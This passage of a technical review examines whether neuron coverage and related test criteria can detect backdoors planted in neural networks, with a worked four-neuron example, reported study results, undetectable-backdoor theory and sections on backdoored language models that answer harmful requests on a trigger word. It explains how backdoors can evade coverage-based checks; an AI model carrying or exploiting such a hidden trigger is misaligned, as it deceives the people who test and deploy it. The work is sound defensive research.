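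Another approach is to look for a direction, a fixed set of changes to many activations at once. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors of 16 language models by adding such changes while the models ran. A direction built from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. No single change switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without damaging the models. The effect of a backdoor may therefore be spread over a combination of activations that is hard to find without the trigger, although the method could also have failed for other reasons.

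### Sparse pathways

A backdoor has a sparse pathway if a small share of the network's neurons carries the trigger's effect to the output, so that disabling them removes the backdoor and leaves ordinary behaviour mostly intact. Ordinary inputs may or may not activate those neurons. If they are active on almost every input, the sparse pathway leaves no gap in coverage.

The seven neurons that Zeng and colleagues describe come closest to the definition, but they are only the end of the pathway. They are in the model's final feed-forward block, and the trigger can appear anywhere in the text, so earlier layers must first pass on the information that it was there. Those layers also process ordinary text, so covering them provides no evidence about the backdoor.

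The pruning results fit the phrase less well. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg removed most of a layer's neurons before the backdoor failed. Its success then dropped sharply, which suggests that a much smaller group of neurons was responsible, but the drop doesn't show how small that group was.

A backdoor spread across many neurons doesn't fit the phrase. In the earlier example, each of the 100 shared neurons changes the lead by 0.07. Disabling any ten leaves a total change of 6.3, which still turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign. No single neuron is necessary, and a tool that examines them one at a time would find only tiny effects.

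Ordinary behaviour can also depend on a small group of neurons, so finding such a group is not in itself a sign of tampering. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that about 100 neurons control one grammatical behaviour of a language model (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). Other ordinary knowledge is more spread out. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026).

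### Is a neuron a meaningful unit?

Neuron coverage is most informative if each neuron represents a single concept. For several years, many researchers thought that most neurons did not. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. One well-known neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept with a combination of neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts.

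If this is right, neuron coverage overstates what the tests have exercised. In the example, a picture of a cat covers the neuron even if no test shows the front of a car. A backdoor could likewise use a neuron that the tests had already covered through an unrelated concept. Testers could instead count the concepts that a second network extracts from the activations, but if that network was trained only on ordinary inputs, the concepts it extracts may not include the trigger.

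In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed the theory in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling them its two poles. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons that extend from one concept to related ones. For example, one neuron learned to detect "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

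Shone and Dunlap reach a similar conclusion by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

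On this view, if a neuron is covered, at least one test has probably used its main function. Coverage doesn't show that the tests have tried every input that leads to that function. For example, a question about the Gospel covers the "John" neuron without testing password cracking. This neuron has its effect through negative activations, so a criterion that counts only values above a positive threshold would miss its actual use.

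Rare uses remain a problem even if most neurons are easy to understand. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second use for tornadoes. A trigger could be a similarly rare use, and a survey of ordinary text would not reveal it. The unexplained share is also large compared with the size of a backdoor. In a block of 12,000 neurons with two poles each, an unexplained 2% would be 480 poles, while the backdoor of Zeng and colleagues needed seven neurons.

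Combinations of neurons still need testing even when each neuron has a clear function. A network with one neuron for noses and another for red can still fail on a red nose. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to process each token, but a larger number of them. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold.

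### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove two results showing that some backdoors are undetectable under certain assumptions. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

One result applies to any machine-learning model but assumes that the tester can only run the model and see its answers. It uses a digital signature scheme and assumes that nobody can efficiently forge a valid signature without the secret key. Coverage tools use information from inside the network, so this result alone does not rule out that they could help.

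The other result holds even if the tester can see the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to certain algorithms that learn from random features, where part of the network keeps its randomly generated values and training adjusts only the rest. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data, but secretly controls the random numbers. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems can't be solved efficiently.

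This second result implies that, for these networks, a high coverage score is no evidence against a backdoor, whichever criterion the testers use. If testers could efficiently build a test suite on which backdoored networks tended to score differently from honest ones, the score would be an efficient detector, which the theorem rules out. The theorem does not cover the usual case, in which an attacker poisons the data and training adjusts all the layers.

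*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that ordinary poisoning cannot give an attacker the same kind of protection. If information about the trigger comes only from the labels of poisoned examples, the training algorithm has to learn the rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same algorithm and recover the rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and was impossible to reconstruct. But reconstructing a trigger is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists, and it requires examples of triggered inputs, which testers who use coverage to check for a trigger don't have.

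## A worked example: full coverage with the trigger never tested

Backdoors that share neurons with ordinary behaviour are the hardest to detect with coverage. Even in a four-neuron network with such a backdoor, tests without the trigger can activate every neuron, cover every neuron pair and produce no wrong answers.

### The network

The network decides whether a picture belongs to a class called "target". It has four inputs, each between 0 and 1. Three of them, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, are the brightness of single pixels. The fourth, *e*, stands for the ordinary evidence in the rest of the picture. The hidden layer has four ReLU neurons:

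- *h*₁ = max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₃ − 0.1)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 0.1)
- *h*₃ = max(0, −*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 0.1)
- *h*₄ = max(0, *e* − 0.2)

The output is *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + 10*h*₄ − 2.3, and a positive *y* means "target". The specification requires "target" if *e* is 0.5 or more and "not target" if *e* is 0.2 or less. In between, either answer is acceptable.

The network meets this specification almost everywhere. If *e* is at least 0.5, *h*₄ alone adds at least 3, so *y* is at least 0.7. If *e* is 0.2 or less, *h*₄ is zero, and *y* is positive only if the other three neurons add up to more than 2.3. Their sum is at most 1.9 with only one on and at most 1.8 with only two on, so all three must be on. They then add up to *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 0.3. The answer is therefore wrong exactly when *e* is 0.2 or less and the three pixels add up to more than 2.6.

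Three bright pixels are the trigger. Even if two of them are at full brightness, the third has to exceed 0.6.

### Six tests

The table shows six ordinary tests, followed by a triggered input that is not in the test suite. Every zero in the hidden-neuron columns comes from a negative sum, so the neuron is off.

| Test | *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ | *e* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | *h*₄ | *y* | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
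| A | 0, 0, 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | either |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | either |
| C | 1, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | either |
| D | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.7 | either |
| E | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.7 | not target |
| F | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.3 | target |
| Triggered | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | not target |

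All six tests meet the specification, although A to D do so only because the specification allows either answer when *e* is 0.3. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 is 100%, and test D alone would achieve this.

Sign-sign coverage (SS) needs a convention for the output. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper that introduced SS, defines a sign only for hidden neurons, and Usman and colleagues leave the output layer out of their formula. Under either definition, a network with one hidden layer would have no pairs to cover, so this example treats the output *y* as the later neuron in each pair. The sign of *y* is the network's answer.

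That gives four pairs. Tests A and D cover (*h*₁, *y*), because *h*₁ goes from off to on, the other three neurons stay on, and *y* goes from positive to negative. In the same way, B and D cover (*h*₂, *y*), C and D cover (*h*₃, *y*), and E and F cover (*h*₄, *y*). SS is therefore 100%.

Between A and D, SS again attributes the change in *y* to the wrong neuron. Switching on *h*₁ adds 0.2 to *y*, but *y* still falls, only because *h*₂ and *h*₃ each drop by 0.7.

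### What the triggered input would add

The triggered input produces a wrong answer, but adding it to the suite would change only one of these scores:

| Criterion | Effect of adding the triggered input | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NC | none | All four neurons are covered |
| SS | none | All four pairs are covered |
| KMNC, any *k* | none | A to E already produced each of its hidden values |
| NBC and SNAC | none | No value is outside the range of ordinary inputs |
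| TKNC, *k* = 3 | none | A and B already put every neuron among the top three |
| *t*-way, any *t* | none | Test E switches the same neurons on and off |
| NLC | rises from 0.034 to 0.047 | Three neurons are high at the same time |

The six tests leave many KMNC sections empty, but ordinary inputs can fill all of them. With the pixels at (*a*, *a*, 0), raising *a* from 0 to 1 takes *h*₁ from 0 to 1.9, its highest possible value. If *e* stays at 0, *y* never rises above −0.4, so every answer is right. Moving the dark pixel to another position does the same for *h*₂ and *h*₃, and raising *e* from 0 to 1 covers the range of *h*₄.

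No triggered input can push a neuron outside these ranges. Whenever the three pixels add up to more than 2.6, each of the first three neurons has a value between 0.5 and 1.3. Every neuron stays within its usual range, so the input is in what Ma and colleagues call the network's "major function region".

Three-way coverage of the neurons does not require three bright pixels, even though the trigger is a combination of three features. Test E switches on *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ with three dim pixels, and the *t*-way criterion does not depend on how strongly the neurons respond.

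NLC does increase because it uses the actual values, but adding the ordinary input (0, 0, 0, 1) instead would raise it further, to 0.051. A tester choosing inputs to increase NLC would have no reason to prefer the triggered input.

### The same scores without the backdoor

Changing the constant in *y* from −2.3 to −2.75 removes the backdoor. The triggered input then gives −0.05, which correctly means "not target". The network now meets the specification for every possible input, because *y* is at most −0.05 when *e* is 0.2 or less and at least 0.25 when *e* is 0.5 or more.

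The two networks have identical hidden neurons, so NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, TKNC and *t*-way coverage of the hidden layer are the same for both on any test suite. NLC is also the same, even if it includes the output, because adding a constant doesn't change how values vary. SS could differ on some suites, since it depends on the sign of *y*, but tests A to F give 100% SS coverage on both networks.

The scores from the six tests would not help a tester determine which of these two networks they had.

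### One activation pattern, two answers

The triggered input has the same activation pattern as test E: *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ are on and *h*₄ is off. Within this pattern, the output simplifies to

*y* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2.6.

Raising the brightness of all three pixels together from 0.3 to 1 never switches a neuron on or off. But the answer changes from right to wrong between a brightness of 0.86, where *y* is −0.02, and 0.87, where *y* is 0.01.

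This can happen in any ReLU network, since the activation pattern fixes the linear formula but the answer also depends on the input. To guarantee a particular answer, *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) has to add the condition that the formula gives that answer. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents (*ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, 2025), and the boundary between two answers can cut through it.

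Gopinath and colleagues compare activation patterns to the paths through a program. But in a program, checking whether three pixels added up to more than 2.6 would be a separate decision, and decision coverage would require a test for each outcome. This network's only such comparison is the final check of whether *y* is positive, and tests E and F already exercise both outcomes.

Ordinary inputs can produce every activation pattern of this network. Pixels at (0, 0, 0) leave the first three neurons off, (1, 1, 0) switches on one of them, (1, 0, 0) switches on two, and (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) switches on all three. Moving the bright pixels around gives all eight combinations. Running each combination with *e* at 0 and at 0.8 takes sixteen tests and covers all sixteen patterns of the hidden layer, which is complete safety coverage. The specification requires a definite answer on each test, and the network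 gets them all right.

### Criteria that include the answer

One objection to tests A to D is that, in aviation software, code counts as exercised only if someone has compared its behaviour with a requirement, and no requirement applies when *e* is 0.3.

Suppose every test must have a required answer, and a neuron at exactly zero counts as off. Ordinary tests then cannot complete SS. To cover (*h*₁, *y*), two tests must leave *h*₄ in the same state, so *e* must be at most 0.2 in both or at least 0.5 in both. Either way, the two tests have the same required answer, so *y* can change sign only if the network gets one of them wrong. SS coverage would stop at one pair in four until someone tested the trigger.

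The original definition avoids this only because it counts a sum of exactly zero as positive. Changing *e* to 0.8 in tests A, B and C and to 0.2 in test D gives every test a required answer and keeps SS at 100%. The change in *y* then comes mostly from *e*, which makes the credit given to *h*₁ even less deserved.

Sekhon and Fleming propose a criterion that takes two neurons from one layer and one from the next, and requires each pair among the three to show all four on/off combinations. If *y* counts as the later neuron, tests without the trigger also fall short of full coverage under this criterion, because only a triggered input can produce *h*₄ off with *y* positive.

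The network without the backdoor would have the same gaps, but no input could fill them. The score alone still doesn't distinguish the two networks, but trying to fill the gaps would. In a larger network, these gaps would be among very many others. On three networks that recognise digits, coverage under Sekhon and Fleming's criterion averaged only 31% after 550 tests generated to raise it.

### Asking a solver instead

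A solver can look for the wrong answer directly. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that observes a network's behaviour on a set of inputs and learns rules linking patterns of neuron activity to answers. Ordinary inputs to the four-neuron network would support the rule that if *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ are on and *h*₄ is off, the answer is "not target". The tool then uses a solver to search for a counterexample, an input with the same pattern but a different answer.

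Whether the solver finds the trigger depends on the region it searches. Prophecy limits the search to the smallest box containing the inputs that support the rule. If test E is the only such input, the box is a single point and the solver will confirm the rule there. Adding three ordinary tests would be enough to expose the backdoor. With *e* at 0, the pixel values (1, 0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6, 1) all give the right answer, and the smallest box around them contains (1, 1, 1).

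The method becomes harder to apply as networks grow. On a small digit recogniser, the solver proved one rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. For a rule about the digit 2, it ruled out six of the nine other digits but timed out on the remaining three, taking 20 minutes in total. This rule uses only on/off states and had no exceptions in the training data, but it was right on 94.66% of new pictures. In practice, too, a pattern that always went with one answer can later go with another.

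*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) uses a solver to search for triggers. For each position of a small square in a picture, the solver looks for pixel values that change the network's answer to a chosen class. The tool then checks whether the same square works on other pictures. On two digit-recognition networks with ten layers of 10 or 20 neurons, the squares it found changed the answer to the attacker's class for 94.7% to 96.7% of pictures. On two larger networks trained on the same poisoned data, the success rate was 39.9% to 81.1%.

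The squares did not always match the planted trigger in position or brightness. All the networks in the experiment had backdoors, so the results don't show how often the tool would find such a square in a clean network. But unlike a coverage score, this search can produce an input that makes the network fail.

### A network with its own trigger detector

The result depends on how the network represents the trigger. Suppose that it has only two hidden neurons, *h*₄ as before and a detector *d*:

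- *d* = max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2.6)
- *y* = 10*h*₄ + 10*d* − 1

This network also meets the specification on tests A to F. On the triggered input (1, 1, 1, 0), *d* is 0.4 and *y* is 3, so the answer is wrong. But *d* is 0 on every test in which the pixels add up to 2.6 or less, so NC cannot exceed 50% however many such tests there are.

Here coverage can help find the trigger. An engineer who investigated why *d* never responds would find equal weights on three pixels and a cut-off of 2.6, which together reveal the trigger. The detector corresponds to the 0xdeadbeef branch.

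A tool that only searches for inputs that raise the score could still miss the fault. The input (1, 1, 1, 0.8) activates *d* and brings NC to 100%, but the test passes because "target" is the right answer when *e* is 0.8. The input (0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0) also brings NC to 100%, but it raises *d* only to 0.05, which isn't enough to make *y* positive, so this test passes too.

### How easily random tests would find the trigger

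In the four-neuron network, random testing would expose the backdoor quickly. The pixel values that add up to more than 2.6 form a pyramid in one corner of the cube of possible values, with a volume of 0.4³/6, or about 1% of the cube. If *e* is also random, it is 0.2 or less in a fifth of the tests, so about one test in 470 gives a wrong answer.

Triggers on pictures usually involve more pixels. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers for image classifiers, describes a square patch as a common choice. If *n* pixels must add up to more than *n* − 0.4, the share of random pixel values that meet the condition is 0.4ⁿ/*n*!:

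| Pixels in the trigger | Share of random pixel values |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1% |
| 4 (2 × 2) | 0.11% |
| 9 (3 × 3) | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16 (4 × 4) | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

At a million tests a second, a tester would need about 1.5 million years on average to hit the trigger with 16 pixels.

This figure depends heavily on how exact the trigger has to be. A total shortfall of 0.4 means that 16 pixels must have an average brightness above 0.975, whereas three pixels need only 0.867. If 0.867 were also enough for the 16 pixels, the share would be about 9 × 10⁻⁹, and the same tester would need about two minutes. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures tend to be similar, so a plain bright patch is much more common than these calculations imply, while a patch with an irregular pattern may be extremely rare.

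The weights in this example were chosen by hand to keep every neuron within its usual range. Training doesn't optimize for this, and some trained backdoors are more like the detector *d*. Experiments on trained networks are needed to find out how often training produces the shared arrangement instead.

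## What the criteria register when triggered inputs are in the test set

Two studies have measured structural coverage on trained networks with backdoors, first with ordinary test inputs and then with triggered ones. Coverage rose with the triggered inputs under some criteria, but had already reached 100% without them under others.

### A white square on handwritten digits

Usman and colleagues planted a backdoor in a digit recogniser by adding a white square to the bottom right corner of 600 of the 60,000 MNIST training pictures. The square was meant to make the network answer "7". The trained network classified 98.63% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 10.38% of pictures with the square. About a tenth of the test pictures are sevens, so the network must have answered "7" for almost every picture with the square.

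They then built test suites of 1,000 pictures in which between 0% and 10% had the square. Each triggered picture replaced an ordinary one, so a larger suite could not explain a higher score. They measured 14 settings of the criteria:

| As the share of triggered pictures grew, coverage | Criteria |
|---|---|
| rose | KMNC (*k* = 10 and 1,000), TKNC (*k* = 1,000), NBC, SNAC |
| fell | TKNC (*k* = 10), NC (*t* = 0.5), sign-value, value-sign |
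| hardly changed | NC (*t* = 0.2 and 0.75) |
| stayed at 100% | NC (*t* = 0), value-value |
| stayed at 0% | sign-sign |

Usman and colleagues scale each criterion's changes relative to that criterion's largest change, so their graph shows the direction of a change but not its size. The changes in all the NC and MC/DC-like settings were too small to tell the suites apart. The rise in TKNC is hard to interpret, because under the usual definition with *k* = 1,000, a single test would cover every neuron in a layer of up to 1,000 neurons.

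The 100% neuron coverage matters more than the increases. The four-neuron example used weights chosen by hand to give full coverage without the trigger, but this network learned a working backdoor through ordinary training, and 1,000 ordinary pictures covered all of its neurons.

Accuracy distinguished the suites better than coverage did, falling steadily from 98.52% with no triggered pictures to 89.60% with 100. A tester who has triggered pictures and knows the right answers can see from accuracy alone that something is wrong.

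### How many pictures cross the same boundary

A coverage score records only whether at least one test met a condition. Usman and colleagues' tool also counts how many tests met it, and this count is more informative than the score for the boundary criteria.

In the ordinary suite, no more than one picture in 1,000 pushed any given neuron outside its usual range. In the suite with 100 triggered pictures, the most affected neuron left its range on an average of 64.6 pictures per run across five runs. This backdoor therefore resembles the earlier example of an active neuron that the trigger drives unusually high.

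The effect was concentrated in few neurons. Under SNAC, the average neuron exceeded its range on only 0.07 pictures, so at most about 7% of neurons can have done so. A tester would see a small increase in the overall score, but the count for a single affected neuron would stand out.

A high count does not necessarily mean a network has a backdoor. Usman and colleagues ran the same test on another digit recogniser with 100 adversarial pictures. The most affected neuron left its range on 69.2 of them, nearly the same as with the white square, but the average under SNAC was 0.68, about ten times higher. The adversarial pictures therefore disturbed the network as a whole much more. A high count confined to a few neurons might be a better sign of a trigger, but comparing two networks is not enough to establish that.

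### A network that reads pictures row by row

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read an input one step at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. Their digit recognisers read a picture row by row. Neuron coverage ignores the order of the steps, so they defined three new criteria:

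- Boundary coverage counts the steps at which some test makes the network keep an unusually large share of its long-term memory.
- Step-wise coverage counts the steps at which some test causes an unusually large change in the short-term memory.
- Temporal coverage divides the sequence into five segments and rates the short-term memory in each as low, medium or high. It then counts how many of the 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns the tests have produced.

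They trained one clean network and one with a backdoor, and measured the coverage of the training pictures for three digits. They then added either ordinary or triggered test pictures:

| Criterion and digit | Clean network, ordinary added | Clean network, triggered added | Backdoored network, ordinary added | Backdoored network, triggered added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-wise, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
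| Step-wise, 6 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Step-wise, 9 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Temporal, 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Temporal, 6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Temporal, 9 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

On the clean network, triggered pictures added no more coverage than ordinary ones. On the backdoored network, they raised step-wise and temporal coverage for all three digits, while boundary coverage stayed the same. The increases are small: MNIST pictures have 28 rows, so a rise in step-wise coverage from 0.18 to 0.25 means seven rows instead of five, and the rise in temporal coverage from 0.30 to 0.33 is about seven more patterns out of 243.

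A tester could not tell from the scores which network has the backdoor. For the digit 0, the backdoored network's step-wise coverage with triggered pictures was 0.25, the same as the clean network's without them. For the digit 6, temporal coverage was twice as high on the backdoored network as on the clean one, even with only ordinary pictures. With only one network of each kind, these differences may come from chance variation in training, but a tester would face the same variation.

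Huang and colleagues say the experiment confirms only that their criteria are sensitive to triggered inputs when the network under test has a backdoor. More accurate detection would require more refined criteria, such as ones that use knowledge about backdoors.

### What a tester without the trigger would see

Both teams knew the trigger and put it in the test set themselves. A tester looking for a hidden trigger would have only the ordinary results. For the digit recogniser of Usman and colleagues, these are 98.52% accuracy and complete coverage under two criteria. For the backdoored LSTM, the ordinary test pictures did not raise any score above the level the training pictures had reached. Testers might take such a plateau as a sign that they have tested enough, even though no test included the trigger.

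In the two experiments, scores on some criteria rose once the test set included a triggered input. To rule out a trigger, a tester would need a score that cannot be high without such an input. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 fails this requirement. Boundary scores did rise with the trigger, but they are normally low when a network is tested on pictures similar to its training data, with or without a backdoor, so a tester cannot infer from a low score that anything is missing.

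### Poisoned reference ranges

Triggered inputs in the reference data can hide a trigger from the boundary criteria, and neither team specifies whether its reference data were clean.

Judging by their counts, Usman and colleagues must have determined the neuron ranges from clean pictures. If they had included the 600 triggered training pictures, a neuron's activation on a new triggered picture would exceed its highest activation on those 600 only about once in 601 attempts. A hundred new triggered pictures would then push the most affected neuron above its range 0.17 times on average, instead of 64.6 times. The ranges may have come from clean pictures because the tool can load the standard MNIST training set automatically.

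The LSTM experiment is harder to judge because Huang and colleagues calculated the training pictures' coverage separately for each digit. In this type of attack, poisoned pictures carry the attacker's label, so a triggered 0 might not have counted among the zeros even if it was in the training set.

A tester who gets both a network and its training data from an untrusted supplier may have only poisoned reference data. This would weaken NBC and SNAC but could help with KMNC. The neuron in the earlier example stays between 0 and 2 on ordinary pictures and reaches 9 on triggered ones. Ordinary tests can cover every section of its range if that range comes from clean data, but they cover only two of nine sections if poisoned data extends the range to 9.

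The gap in that neuron's activations is a useful clue, because the tester can look up which training pictures produced the high values and may find the same white square on all of them. But the gap is in only one neuron among many, and a rare harmless picture can also widen a neuron's range.

### Searching for a trigger by raising coverage

Testers who lack the trigger could search for it automatically with coverage-guided fuzzing, which keeps altered inputs that raise coverage and alters them further. DeepHunter and the guided searches of Ren and colleagues use this method. *TensorFuzz* (2018) was an early application to neural networks, and *Fuzzing the brain* (2025) applies it to networks that control neurostimulation. In *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), one version of the fuzzer keeps an input if it activates at least one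 neuron that no earlier input activated.

This rule can help only while some neurons remain uncovered. On the digit recogniser of Usman and colleagues, 1,000 ordinary pictures would cover every neuron at a threshold of 0, and the rule would then not favour a picture with part of a white square. A boundary criterion could do better, because if half a square pushed the affected neuron slightly above its range, the program would keep that picture and might complete the square later. Usman and colleagues did not test this, and many harmless changes would also push neurons out of range, leaving the program less time to work on partial squares.

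Fuzzing also needs an oracle, a rule for deciding which outputs are faults. Huang and colleagues' tool compares each changed input with the original and counts a different answer as a fault only if the two inputs are close together. A conspicuous patch may exceed the permitted distance, and the tool would then not report the backdoor even after finding its trigger.

Reaching full coverage does not necessarily reveal many more faults. Huang and colleagues generated 10,000 randomly altered digits, which reached 57% boundary coverage and 52% step-wise coverage and included 226 adversarial examples. A search aimed at the uncovered conditions raised both coverage figures to 100% but found only 244 adversarial examples.

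The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) says that guided fuzzing has found backdoor triggers in ordinary software and that researchers are becoming interested in similar methods for machine learning. It also says that exhaustive fuzzing quickly requires too much computation, especially when a trigger combines several features.

### CatchBackdoor

A more successful approach follows the neurons that influence the answer. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CatchBackdoor*, measure each neuron's contribution, meaning how strongly a small change in its activation would affect the network's error on a given picture. The neurons with the largest contributions in each layer form the picture's neural path. The method has four steps:

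1. Find the neural path of an ordinary picture, or of random noise if no pictures are available.
2. Adjust the input repeatedly to increase the contributions of the neurons on its path, and record which neurons appear most often.
3. Calculate which pixels most affect the resulting path, and add that pattern to the original picture as a candidate trigger.
4. Do this for many pictures. If more than half of the altered pictures receive the same label, report a backdoor.

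In a backdoored network, the paths should converge on the one the real trigger uses, wherever the search begins. On a digit recogniser, the overlap with that path levelled off at about 0.6 after 35 rounds. An overlap of 1 would mean the two paths contained exactly the same neurons.

Jin and colleagues compared their method with eight others on seven types of network, using up to eleven attacks. The table shows some of their results for AlexNet, which classifies small photographs. Each percentage is the share of altered pictures that received the suspected label, not the share of backdoors found. A dash means the method missed the backdoor.

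| Attack | Neural Cleanse | ABS | UNICORN | CatchBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 81.6% | 90.4% | 92.0% | 93.6% |
| Trigger not visible in the training pictures (Hidden Trigger) | – | – | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Correctly labelled training pictures (Sleeper Agent) | – | 72.6% | 67.2% | 70.2% |
| Designed to evade detection (ABE) | – | – | 79.8% | 83.0% |
| Designed to evade detection (DFST) | – | – | 63.2% | 61.4% |

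CatchBackdoor detected the backdoors in all of these comparisons, including those on the other networks. On AlexNet, it detected even a 22-by-22-pixel trigger in a 32-by-32 image, whereas Neural Cleanse already failed at 10 by 10. But UNICORN, another tool that reconstructs triggers, did almost as well on many attacks, so neural paths may not be essential to the result.

Some detections were close to the 50% limit, such as DFST on a larger network, VGG-16, where the share was 54.8%. Clean networks mostly stayed below the limit. With limits between 40% and 60%, the AUC was usually above 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

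The ABE result supports the concern that a backdoor may depend on several neurons together. When Jin and colleagues followed only one neuron per layer, the altered pictures seldom produced the attacker's label. When they followed three, the pictures produced it more than 65% of the time.

CatchBackdoor assumes that a backdoor has one trigger and one target label. It failed to detect Marksman, an attack with several possible targets. TopoTrigger and UNICORN detected it narrowly, at 54.0% and 56.2%. Jin and colleagues think that several targets create several paths, so the search doesn't settle on one. They also found CatchBackdoor weaker than K-Arm, a competing method, on some attacks that leave the training labels correct.

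To test whether an informed attacker could evade the method, they trained networks either to even out the contributions of neurons or to make the contributions for triggered pictures similar to those for ordinary ones. Between 85.0% and 88.3% of the altered pictures still received the attacker's label. This is encouraging, but the first approach affected only five neurons in the next-to-last layer, and a determined attacker could do more.

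Jin and colleagues also ran their tool, CatchBackdoor, on 200 publicly available networks that estimate a person's age or gender. CatchBackdoor and two other tools all flagged the same three networks as suspicious. Nobody had established whether these networks contained planted backdoors, and a network can learn a pattern that has the same effect even if no attacker planted it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can be used on downloaded networks, but not how often its warnings are right.

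The method uses fuzzing and paths, but it strengthens the most influential neurons instead of looking for untested ones to raise a coverage score. Its evidence of a backdoor is a pattern that changes the network's answers, so its success does not show that a network with high coverage is less likely to have a backdoor.

### Coverage as an alarm

Activation ranges can also serve as an alarm while a network is in use. In Usman and colleagues' digit recogniser, an alarm on the neuron most affected by the trigger would have flagged about 65% of the triggered pictures and at most one ordinary picture in 1,000. But they could identify that neuron only because they had the trigger. An alarm on every neuron would also flag harmless but unusual inputs, like the typing errors in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

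Several researchers have built or proposed such alarms, usually with examples of the inputs they want to catch:

- *AntidoteRT* (2022) learns patterns of neuron activity that identify poisoned inputs. It assumes that the test set already contains a small percentage of them, with their correct labels.
- *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes agents that navigate a simple grid world. Some neurons had clearly different activations when the trigger was in view, compared with when the goal was in view.
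- *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the number of activated neurons to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. These do not rely on a planted trigger.

*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) objects that detecting a backdoor when the network encounters a triggered input is too late. That is true if the purpose is to decide whether to deploy the network, but an alarm could still prevent harm if the system can reject a suspicious input before acting on it. A car, for example, could slow down instead of relying on its reading of an unusual road sign.

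### Language models

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have used structural coverage to search for planted triggers in a language model. The most extensive study of coverage in such models, by Ren and colleagues, did not include backdoors. Recent methods for finding triggers use other signals.

One reason to doubt coverage comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They planted backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests when a trigger word is present. The model represented harmful requests with the trigger very similarly to harmless ones. If this similarity extends to individual neurons, harmless test prompts would already cover most of what the trigger activates. Their defense searches for words that make the model treat a harmful request as harmless, then removes the neurons responsible.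 Removing about 0.1% of neurons reduced the backdoors' success by more than 95%.

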